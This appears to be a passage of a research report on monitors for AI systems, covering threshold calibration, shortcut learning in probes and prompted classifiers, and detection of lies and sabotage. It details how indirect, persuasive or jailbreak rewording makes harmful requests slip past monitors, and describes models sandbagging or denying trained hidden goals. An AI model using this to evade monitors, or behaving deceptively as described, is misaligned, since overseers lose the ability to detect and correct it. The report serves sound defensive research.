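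An operator who wants more confidence than that has to choose a higher threshold. The highest one that the data can suggest is the top score among the m harmless test cases, with an alarm only for scores above it. Let α be the largest acceptable FPR, and consider the fraction α of harmless traffic with the highest scores. If at least one test case falls in that fraction, the threshold is high enough. The threshold is too low only if all m cases miss it, which has probability (1 − α)^m. To keep this probability at or below δ, the operator needs

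m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula requires at least 29 harmless cases for an FPR budget of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer cases, this method can't certify any threshold, however good the monitor is.

These are minimum numbers, and an operator who tests more harmless cases can catch more harm. The equal-spread monitor from the previous section, for example, catches 50% of harmful cases at an FPR of 1%. With 299 harmless cases, the certified threshold would typically catch only about 31%, because the top score usually lies well above the 1% point. With 1,000 cases, the operator can safely set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, and the monitor would typically catch 39%. With 10,000 cases, an even lower-ranked score is safe, and the monitor would typically catch 47%.

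The calculation raises a probability to the power m, which is valid only if the m cases are independent. Suppose a tester's 300 harmless rows are ten near-copies of each of 30 conversations, and copies get the same score. The chance that the threshold's false-positive rate exceeds 1% is then 0.99^30, or 74%, instead of the 5% that 300 independent rows would give. Rows from the same user, template or agent task cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

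The cases also have to come from the traffic that the monitor will see in use, since the top score among Dolly prompts is a poor guide to scores on ToxicChat. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail that measures text similarity. At the chosen threshold, the guardrail raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. If those had been independent cases from the right population, we could be 95% confident that the FPR was below about 1.5%. But on new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

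Harmless cases from deployment are usually easy to get. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of containing any harm, so the operator can use it almost as it is. It would still be sensible to read the few conversations with the highest scores, because a harmful one could set the threshold too high. Checking the true positive rate (TPR) is much harder, because a random sample contains almost no harmful cases.

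### One alarm per step or one per run

An FPR also depends on what counts as a case. A monitor for an AI agent may score every step, but if any alarm stops the run or sends the whole run to a reviewer, then the run is the alarm unit, meaning the thing that a single alarm affects.

If each harmless step has a false-alarm probability p and the steps are independent, a run of n steps raises at least one false alarm with probability

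1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a twenty-step run, the operator would have to lower the per-step rate to about 0.26%.

Steps in the same run are rarely independent. Gao points out that for runs of n steps, an FPR of p per step only limits the rate per run to between p and np. With ten-step runs and an FPR of 5% per step, a monitor flags 5% of runs if it raises an alarm at every step of the runs it flags, and 50% if each alarm falls in a different run. Two monitors with the same AUROC and the same FPR per step can therefore have very different operating costs.

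The solution is to choose the threshold from the highest scores in each harmless run. This accounts for any dependence between steps, and the sample-size formula applies again, with each run counted as one case. An operator would need 59 harmless runs for a 5% budget, no matter how many steps they contain. The runs must be realistic in length, because longer runs have more chances to produce a high score.

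### Gao's tests on agents

Gao tried this approach on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for tool-using agents in which an attacker hides instructions in the data a tool returns. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B. Just after the agent received the attacker's text, the monitors predicted whether it would do what the attacker wanted.

The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao treated the ten attempts together as one alarm unit. A false alarm meant that at least one harmless attempt in the case raised an alarm, and a detection meant that at least one harmful attempt did. Some cases had attempts of both kinds and so counted towards both rates. Gao chose the thresholds on 100 other cases and then ran the test once:

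| Monitor | False alarms, 5% budget | Cases caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Cases caught, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations, last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text and last-token activations | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations, mean | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

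The mean-pooled probe, a secondary design in Gao's plan, had the highest AUROC (0.92, calculated over single attempts), but it caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate. The other three monitors had AUROCs of about 0.8, calculated over whole cases. At the thresholds chosen for a 10% false-alarm rate, they caught more than half of the harmful cases, but their actual false-alarm rates were 19% to 20%.

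Gao had enough calibration cases to certify both thresholds. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the last-token probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. But the two sets contained different user tasks, and the scores apparently shifted between them. On Gao's high-stakes and refusal tasks, the thresholds mostly stayed within their budgets.

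An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group of cases. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. They made up 14% of the harmless Slack cases but less than 3% of all harmless cases.

On ST-WebAgentBench, a test of agents that operate websites, a probe predicted whether an agent would fail its task with an AUROC of 0.87. But Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, each based on a different task template, and even a 10% false-positive budget requires 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. This made its FPR zero, which Gao rightly doesn't count as a success. The usable test runs contained 2,237 scored steps, so a tester who treated steps as independent cases might never have noticed the shortage.

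These results show how monitors can fail but are too limited to estimate how often they do. Both tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. AgentDojo supplied 38 harmful cases, two fewer than Gao's planned minimum, and covered only one kind of attack.

Gao chose the ten-attempt unit as a stress test for systems that retry tasks. It doesn't represent an agent that runs once, or a monitor that stops the agent at the first alarm. When Gao recalculated the results with only the first attempt at each case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting with no false alarms, compared with 2 of 38 for ten attempts. The numbers are tiny, but the results suggest that the alarm unit can matter as much as the choice of monitor.

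### Do prompted classifiers escape the problem?

A prompted classifier that answers yes or no has no threshold that could be tuned on the wrong data, but its detection and false-alarm rates can still change when the data, the prompt or the model changes. A prompted classifier that gives a rating or a probability needs a threshold, just as a probe does. Thresholds can also fail for monitors that read text instead of activations. Gao's text monitor, which used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, produced false alarms at twice the allowed rate.

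A monitor's false positive rate (FPR) depends on the traffic it sees. With the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of Kramár and colleagues' ordinary short prompts but 14% of their harmless security questions. If such questions make up 1% of a service's harmless traffic, the overall FPR is about 0.4%. If a security company then signs up and raises their share to 10%, the FPR rises to about 1.7%, even though the monitor hasn't changed. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for this kind of change, in which a fixed classifier agrees less and less with the intended policy as the cases change.

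Rewording the prompt can have a large effect too. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to judge the same replies to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the prompt, Claude judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful. Prompts with the same structure and framing of the judge's role, differing only in wording, gave results up to 20 percentage points apart.

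Most of that variation came from copyright requests, where the share moved by 40 percentage points and people might also disagree about what counts as harmful. The share moved by 4 points for chemical and biological requests and by 3.5 for cybercrime. A prompted classifier for weapons or cyberattacks may therefore vary much less than the overall figure. Zhang had no human labels, so the study does not show which prompt's verdicts were right.

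The third source of change is the model version. An operator that uses another company's model through an interface may not know when the provider changes it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied language models that rate text quality and found that switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash moved ratings by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an operator's threshold is 0.90 and all ratings rise by 0.05, every case that used to score between 0.85 and 0.90 now raises an alarm. Li didn't test safety monitors, whose ratings might move more or less.

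Probes have a similar problem when the monitored model changes. After an update, Duan's high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points in TPR at a 1% FPR. The TPR figure is rough because each test had at most about 150 harmless cases. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning and doing quick spot checks after quantization.

Li detects a changed classifier by keeping a fixed set of human-labeled examples and having the classifier rescore some of them at regular intervals. The examples and labels never change, so if the scores shift, the classifier must have changed. In Li's tests, this method detected the switch between Gemini versions in all 60 runs. The choice of statistical test matters, because a standard significance test repeated after every new score gave a false warning in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

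A fixed set of test cases can't show that traffic has changed, so the operator needs fresh cases. When harm is rare, the simplest check is to count alarms. If a monitor set for a 1% false positive rate starts to flag 3% of all conversations on a service where one in 10,000 is harmful, nearly all the extra alarms are probably false. The operator can then read a sample of the flagged conversations and choose a new threshold from recent traffic. Automating the choice of threshold would be risky, because an attacker could raise it by sending enough high-scoring requests. A steady alarm rate also doesn't show that the monitor still catches harm, because harmful cases are too few to affect the count much.

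## Do probes detect harm, or the wording and refusals that go with it?

Probes respond to harm, wording and refusals. A simple probe trained on public datasets depends heavily on a request's wording and source, though on unfamiliar data it usually does better than a classifier that only counts words. Probes that use the activations just before the model's reply mostly track whether the model is about to refuse. Classifiers built from language models also respond to wording, but fewer studies have measured how much.

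A classifier has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the label in its training data but not in general. Suppose all the harmful training texts are short commands and all the harmless ones are long emails. A probe could separate them by length alone. It would have an AUROC of 1 on new texts from the same sources, but it would miss a harmful request inside a long email.

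Researchers check for shortcuts by changing the test data, or by training a simple text-only classifier (a text baseline) on the same examples as the probe. Some baselines use word counts that give rare words more weight (TF-IDF). Others use sentence embeddings, where a separate model turns each text into one vector. If a baseline does as well as the probe, the test gives no evidence that the activations add anything, although the two may be using different cues.

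### Recognising the dataset

Researchers often build a training set by combining public datasets, many of which are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. *When Benchmarks Lie* combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five, including a collection of Enron company emails, contain only harmless ones. A probe that recognises an Enron email can label it harmless without detecting whether it contains an attack.

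Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The tester trains the probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. In ordinary cross-validation, texts from every dataset appear in both the training and the test data. The two methods gave very different results:

| Monitored model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
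|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The share of misranked pairs rose from less than 1% to between 8% and 17%. Performance also varied a lot between datasets. The Llama probe caught 91% of requests in AdvBench but only 43% in HarmBench, although both are collections of plainly harmful requests. In a dataset of attacks on tool-using agents, it caught 99% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

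Some of the drop in AUROC may come from pooling the scores of different probes, which can run higher on one dataset than on another. It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from recognising datasets. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 89% of the time from the raw activations, and 97% of the time from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. This doesn't prove that the probe uses that information. In a probe built on those features, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights lost at least half their weight or changed sign when one of the datasets was left out of training. But setting all 14 to zero changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.001.

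### Trigger words and phrasing

Probes can do even worse when their training data are less varied. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models, each time using one collection of harmful prompts and the harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

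A badly placed threshold can cause a low detection rate, but it can't explain all of these results. With one of the two training collections, the probes on six of the seven models flagged a smaller share of harmful requests in HarmBench than of harmless prompts in Dolly. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shares were 0.5% for HarmBench and 4.8% for Dolly. The harmful examples in that collection were questions, while the harmless ones, from Alpaca, were mostly instructions, so the probes may have learned to tell questions from instructions.

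Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but only 0% to 17% after GPT-4o rephrased them. Phrasing therefore strongly affected which prompts the probes flagged.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently, as in "How to kill a Python process". The study's word-count classifiers reached 84% to 100% accuracy on texts from their training sources. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by word counts, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on the same words.

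Other evidence suggests that probes capture somewhat more than vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on XSTest had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 across four models when tested on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts also sound harmful. A text classifier trained on the same examples had an AUROC of 0.640. But at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts.

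### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A harmful request and a legitimate one can share a topic and most of their vocabulary. For example, one person may want to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation, while another wants to adapt it for an attack. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on 450 such matched pairs, which language models wrote and Schwarz reviewed by hand.

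Schwarz trained probes for five models on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, and trained text baselines on the same 200 requests. The main test used 70 of the pairs:

| | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word and character counts | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |

The baselines fell almost to chance but the probes didn't, so the probes had detected something that the counts missed. The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs. Their AUROCs were lower because AUROC also compares requests from different pairs, and a harmless question about malware may score higher than a harmful request on a milder topic.

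The probes were still of little practical use on these requests. At thresholds chosen on the training sources, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Schwarz also tried logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear classifier on the same activations. These flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

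Ordinary tests that use safe prompts with alarming words would not have revealed the problem. At the same thresholds, Schwarz's main probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes did far worse on those prompts, so sensitivity to trigger words seems to depend on the probe's design and training.

### Rewording requests for 15 models

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made the broadest comparison of probes and text baselines in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 38 activation readers on 15 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The readers include linear probes, small neural networks and versions of Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025. Latent Guard scores a request by whether its activations are closer to the average for known harmful requests or the average for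 known harmless ones.

On held-back prompts from the training sources, every method was nearly perfect. The activation readers had AUROCs of at least 0.998, and even word counts reached 0.96 to 0.98. The researchers therefore based their comparison on 2,248 reworded prompts, whose wording points towards the wrong label:

| Prompts | Number | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 662 | Slang, dialect, technical terms, misspellings or question form |
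| Harmful | 750 | A persuasive argument that makes the request sound legitimate |
| Harmful | 300 | Jailbreak wording |
| Harmless | 300 | Jailbreak wording |
| Harmless | 236 | Alarming words in an ordinary instruction |

One of the alarming but harmless prompts asks for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

The next table gives median results across the 15 models. A model's own refusals are a natural comparison, because refusing a request in effect flags it with no extra computation. The models refused a median of 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The readers in this table use activations from the last token of the user's request.

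| Method | Training examples per class | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, as published | 100 | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard | 2,000 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Word counts | 2,000 | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear probe | 2,000 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Neural-network probe | 2,000 | 0.81 | 36% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear | 2,000 | 0.79 | 33% |
| Sentence embeddings, neural network | 2,000 | 0.81 | 35% |
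| Llama Guard 3 | Already trained | 0.81 | 40% |

The published Latent Guard ranked the prompts worse than a word-count classifier did on every model. The word-count classifier had 20 times as much training data, but giving Latent Guard the same amount barely helped. The linear probe beat word counts by about 0.06 and roughly tied with sentence embeddings. So these two methods got little from the activations that an ordinary embedding model couldn't provide. A probe may still take less compute, because the embeddings require running another model.

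The same study shows how a probe can appear to withstand jailbreaks. When the researchers set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the models had answered, and 72% of the persuasive ones. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, a problem that would not appear in a test without difficult harmless prompts.

### Harm or the plan to refuse

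Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. The model has processed the whole request by the last token of the message, but it doesn't produce the first word of its reply until after the last added token. The activations at that last added token therefore also carry information about whether the reply will begin with a refusal.

Latent Guard did much better at this later position, where its AUROC rose to 0.78 and it caught 44% of the harmful prompts. It beat the model's own refusals on 12 of the 15 models, with a median gain of 7 percentage points, and did clearly worse on none.

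This gain is less useful if the monitor only detects that the model is likely to refuse, because it will then miss harmful requests the model would answer. Ordinary test results can't show whether this happens, since models tend to refuse harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at prompts that one model refuses and another answers.

For models A and B, let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's monitor separates A's refusals from A's answers on these prompts, and let π_BA be the same for B. The test statistic is

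Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

Suppose both monitors give each prompt the same score, based only on how harmful the request sounds. B answers every prompt that A refuses, so if π_AB is 0.7, π_BA is 0.3 and Π is 0. If each monitor instead perfectly predicts its own model's refusals, both AUROCs and Π are 1.

On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. The model's probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word had a Π of 0.49. Of the 38 readers, those with a Π of at least 0.25 caught 4 to 10 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did. Those with a Π of 0.18 or less caught at most 3 points more, and none beat the refusals consistently across models. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25.

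A linear probe applied just before the reply caught 8 points more than the refusals did when trained on 100 examples per class, but 2.5 points less when trained on 2,000. More examples of harm should improve a harm detector, but here they seem to have moved the probe away from the refusal signal that had made it effective.

Part of the gain also came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each reply for a list of refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as an answer. In a check of 135 such "answers" to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the rest were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals worded differently. However, the researchers read the openings of 12 flagged "answers" and found that three or four complied outright, so the readers do catch some requests that the model is willing to answer.

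There are two exceptions to the finding that probes detect no more than text baselines and refusals do. With 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe at the end of the request ranked harmful prompts wrapped in persuasive arguments better than the linear embedding classifier did. Its AUROC on these prompts was 0.11 higher, and the difference was clear on all 15 models.

The other exception is for alarming but harmless prompts. When the researchers set the threshold on these prompts alone, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did, while the neural network on sentence embeddings and Llama Guard 3 each gained only about 3 points. The probe was trained on many harmless requests that sound alarming, but the embedding network was trained on the same data and didn't benefit in the same way. At that threshold, however, the probe also flagged 59% of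 the harmless prompts with jailbreak wording, while the models refused only 4% of them.

These results cover only methods that read a single token position, not attention probes or the rolling-window probes that performed well on Gemini. The thresholds also rest on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model, so small differences in the share of harmful prompts caught mean little.

### Removing the evidence from the text

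Probes for a model's own behaviour can have a similar weakness. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes meant to detect bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). A transcript may contain text that reveals the behaviour, such as a system prompt telling the model to underperform or reasoning in which the model says it will. Removing this text lowered the probes' AUROCs by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale.

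They also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test. The AUROC for sandbagging dropped from 0.89 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

A probe that responds to a written admission of sandbagging has detected real sandbagging. But a prompted classifier could find the same admission in the text, so the result gives no reason to prefer the probe. The comparison with the specially trained models is also imperfect, because their training may have changed how they represent the behaviour. Researchers would need separate tests to find out whether probes can catch lies that leave no trace in the text.

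### Where trained classifiers beat prompted ones

Probes can also find patterns that a capable prompted classifier misses. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues created nine tasks that involve analysing a model's reasoning, and compared probes and word-count classifiers trained on labelled data with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prompted with or without a few examples. On six tasks, the trained or other non-prompted methods did better than GPT-5.2.

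The probes and GPT-5.2 differed most clearly on a task that asks whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end, so the researchers balanced the test cases by length to remove this shortcut. The probes they trained on non-mathematical material all had AUROCs above 0.90 on maths puzzles. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance when its examples or thresholds came from the non-mathematical material. It predicted that Qwen3-32B would stop in at least 93% of cases, but Qwen3-32B stopped in only half.

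Another task asks whether Qwen adopted an answer because the user said that a Stanford professor favoured it. The score multiplies the true positive rate by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly passes, so guessing gives 0.25:

| Method | Questions like the training data | Questions about everyday physics |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
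| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |

GPT-5.2's score fell sharply on the new questions even though it had no training examples to learn a shortcut from. The new questions may be harder, or its judgements may not carry over to them. A drop on unfamiliar data therefore does not by itself prove shortcut learning.

Probes did not always transfer well. In one task, monitors predicted whether a passage of reasoning would make Qwen report more or less confidence in its answer. Probes and word counts did best on material like their training data, but their scores fell almost to zero on a new subject, while the prompted monitors' scores fell less. An attention probe still had an AUROC of 0.6 on the new subject, so its threshold was part of the problem.

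Ivanova and colleagues don't conclude that probes are better monitors. The probes had hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 had a handful or none. Some tests were small, and the one on predicting when the model will stop had only 58 cases. The researchers deliberately looked for tasks on which prompted monitors fall short, and most of the tasks don't resemble realistic monitoring. Word counts also did well overall, so many of the useful patterns were in the text.

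### Do prompted classifiers follow surface cues?

Prompted classifiers can also exploit flaws in a dataset. In an early version of the professor task, the hint sometimes pointed to a wrong answer. Prompted classifiers had AUROCs above 0.96 on this version, often because they could check whether Qwen's answer was right. Ivanova and colleagues removed this shortcut by making every hint correct.

The best evidence on harmful requests comes from Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, which compares different wordings of the same 647 requests. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with nothing softened. Language models checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless conversations. These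 are the shares of harmful requests flagged:

| Monitor | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% |

The first four monitors are language models fine-tuned for safety. Gpt-oss-safeguard is the closest to a prompted classifier because it applies a written policy. Its detection rate changed the least with wording, but it still missed more requests when they were indirect. On the indirect requests, it had a lower AUROC than the linear probe (0.86 against 0.91), but it detected 59% of them, compared with the probe's 43%.

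Some drop is reasonable, because an indirect request is weaker evidence of bad intent. But the monitored model, Gemma-4-31B, often gave harmful help anyway. In eight attempts at each request, it answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once, but only 12 of the blunt ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344, and the linear probe missed 270.

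Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. Adding the average difference between its activations on blunt and indirect requests made the classifier flag all of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%. When Karne calculated the difference from harmless requests alone, the share still rose to 96%, so bluntness affected the verdict even when it had nothing to do with harm.

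Mishra and colleagues found similar effects in two text-only classifiers. When a persuasive argument was added to requests that Llama Guard 3 had flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% of them. Jev, a commercial classifier that judged requests against a written definition of harm, did much better overall, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the reworded prompts. It caught 67% of the harmful ones at the same false-alarm rate as the refusals. But persuasive arguments still changed its verdict on 46% of the requests it had flagged in plain form.

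Most of the persuasive requests dropped below Llama Guard 3's threshold, but they still tended to score above harmless ones, so persuasion hardly changed the AUROC.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) finds that many safety classifiers rely on signs of refusal as a shortcut when they judge whether a model's reply is harmful, which is consistent with an imbalance in their training data.

The wording of the instructions matters too, as it did in Zhang's tests of Claude. *When Benchmarks Lie* tests four prompts for a Llama-3.1-8B classifier that looks for instructions hidden in outside material. Detection ranged from 11% to 93%, and false alarms on harmless prompts from 1.4% to 18.9%. The prompt with the highest detection rate told the model to act as a security analyst, but it also led the model to flag 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Most of these tests used small or specialised classifiers,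 so there is less evidence about how reworded requests affect strong general-purpose models.

### Training without the shortcut

Better training examples can reduce these problems. When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-back pairs from the same collection and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections. The activations already contained the necessary information, but probes could largely fit the original examples without it. A word-count classifier trained on pairs from the first collection also reached about 0.95 on that collection, so much of the information was in the words too.

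Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on different versions of the requests and measured the share it caught of the indirect requests that Gemma answered:

| Training data | Indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

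When only the harmful examples used indirect wording, the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Using the same three wordings for harmless requests mostly removed that shortcut.

Adding hard negatives (harmless examples that resemble harmful ones) can teach a classifier a new shortcut. Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench to training data containing the harmful requests in their original wording, and detection of the indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%. The added prompts are indirect and close to harmful topics, so the classifier apparently learned that this style is safe. A developer who adds hard negatives therefore also needs harmful examples written in the same style.

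Adjusting the training method seems to help less. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports seven standard methods for making probes transfer better between datasets, including giving some examples more weight and removing the directions in the activations that best identify a dataset. The largest improvement in accuracy on datasets held out of training was 0.7 percentage points. Removing the dataset directions lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset apparently also help to identify attacks, so it is hard to remove information about the dataset without also losing information about attacks.

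## Can probes catch lies and sabotage that a reader of the transcript misses?

Probes sometimes catch lies and sabotage that a transcript reader misses. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probes usually caught more sabotage than prompted classifiers that could read only an agent's actions and visible messages. Probes can also tell a lie from an honest answer with the same wording, which a text-only monitor can't do without other information. But at a 2% false positive rate, probes caught a median of only 40% of lies about hidden goals, and the model's own odds of answering "yes" or "no" were about as informative as the probes. A classifier that can read the model's written reasoning often does better than a probe.

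### What can activations add?

Activations contain nothing that isn't already in the model's input and weights. Once the text is fixed, the weights determine every activation, so anyone who had both could recompute them. Gao states this formally. Let O be the text, Y the label that the monitor tries to predict, and A = f_θ(O) the activations of a model with weights θ. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much A reveals about Y to someone who already knows O. It is zero because any rule h that turns activations into an alarm gives a rule h(f_θ(O)) that turns text into the same alarm. An ideal reader could apply that rule and do at least as well as the probe.

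Unlike an ideal reader, a real prompted classifier may miss a pattern that the monitored model has already computed, and a probe can then beat it without any privileged information. The classifier also works without access to the monitored model's weights θ. When θ is unknown, the activations can reveal something about it, and I(Y; A | O) can be greater than zero. Suppose two models both write "I have no hidden goal", and only one of them is lying. A classifier that sees only that sentence has to guess, so its AUROC is 0.5, while a probe could in principle reach 1.

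In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's deception team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics, and to deny this goal unless the user gave a password. A reader who sees only the denial has no evidence that it is a lie. But someone who read twenty of the model's physics answers would probably notice the word, so the value of access to the model's internals depends on how much of its behaviour the reader has seen.

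The team argues that a model must represent the truth internally to keep a false story consistent across many situations. It concedes that a model could also learn to answer "No" automatically, and that a probe can lose information or pick out the wrong representation. Researchers at FAR.AI, an organisation that promotes white-box methods, also ran the largest study of those methods in this report.

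A comparison can also favour the probe because the monitored model received text, such as a system prompt, that the classifier was not given. Gao therefore asks researchers to state any such omission.

### Contextual and introspective falsehoods

Because it is hard to establish that a model intends to deceive, Hollinsworth and colleagues train probes to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. This definition excludes statements that are misleading but true, though it includes any true statement that the model believes to be false.

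In a contextual falsehood, the transcript shows what the model believes. For example, a careful reader can catch an agent telling the user that a payment went through after a tool reported that it failed. In an introspective falsehood, the evidence of the model's belief is outside the transcript, so researchers have to establish the belief another way, such as by asking the model the same question without the pressure to lie or by training the belief into it.

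Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because the same label is valid for every model that processes the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods and statements that contradict well-known facts, then tested whether the probes could also detect introspective falsehoods.

### The training data and the four probes

The training collection, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In the most common design, the assistant first answers a question honestly or falsely, and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" This gives four combinations:

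| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Is the reply a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | No |
| Honest | No | Yes |
| False | Yes | Yes |
| False | No | No |

Neither the word "yes" nor a false first answer reveals the reply's label, so a probe needs some signal that the reply doesn't match what came before. The researchers also balanced the collection by label and controlled for transcript length and number of messages. Claude Fable 5's check of a sample suggested that about 0.7% of the labels were wrong.

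All four probe designs use activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simplest is an ensemble of linear probes, one per layer, applied to the last token. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network.

The third, called early-fusion covariance (EFC), covers all tokens in the last user message and reply. It joins the six layers' activations at each token and compresses them into a vector g_t of 64 numbers. It then computes an average over the n tokens and a covariance matrix:

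C = (1/n) Σ (g_t − ḡ)(g_t − ḡ)ᵀ,

where ḡ is the mean of the g_t. The average shows which features are present, and the covariance shows which of them tend to rise and fall together from token to token. The final score is a weighted sum of features from both. The researchers adapted this design from an unpublished library by Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models' internals.

The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and then between layers, four times. For the largest Qwen model it has 7.3 million parameters, compared with about 25,000 for the linear ensemble.

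On held-out FIBS transcripts, the axial and EFC probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.997, compared with an average of 0.925 for the single-layer linear probes. This ranking did not always hold in the tests on agents.

### Turning sabotage into a false statement

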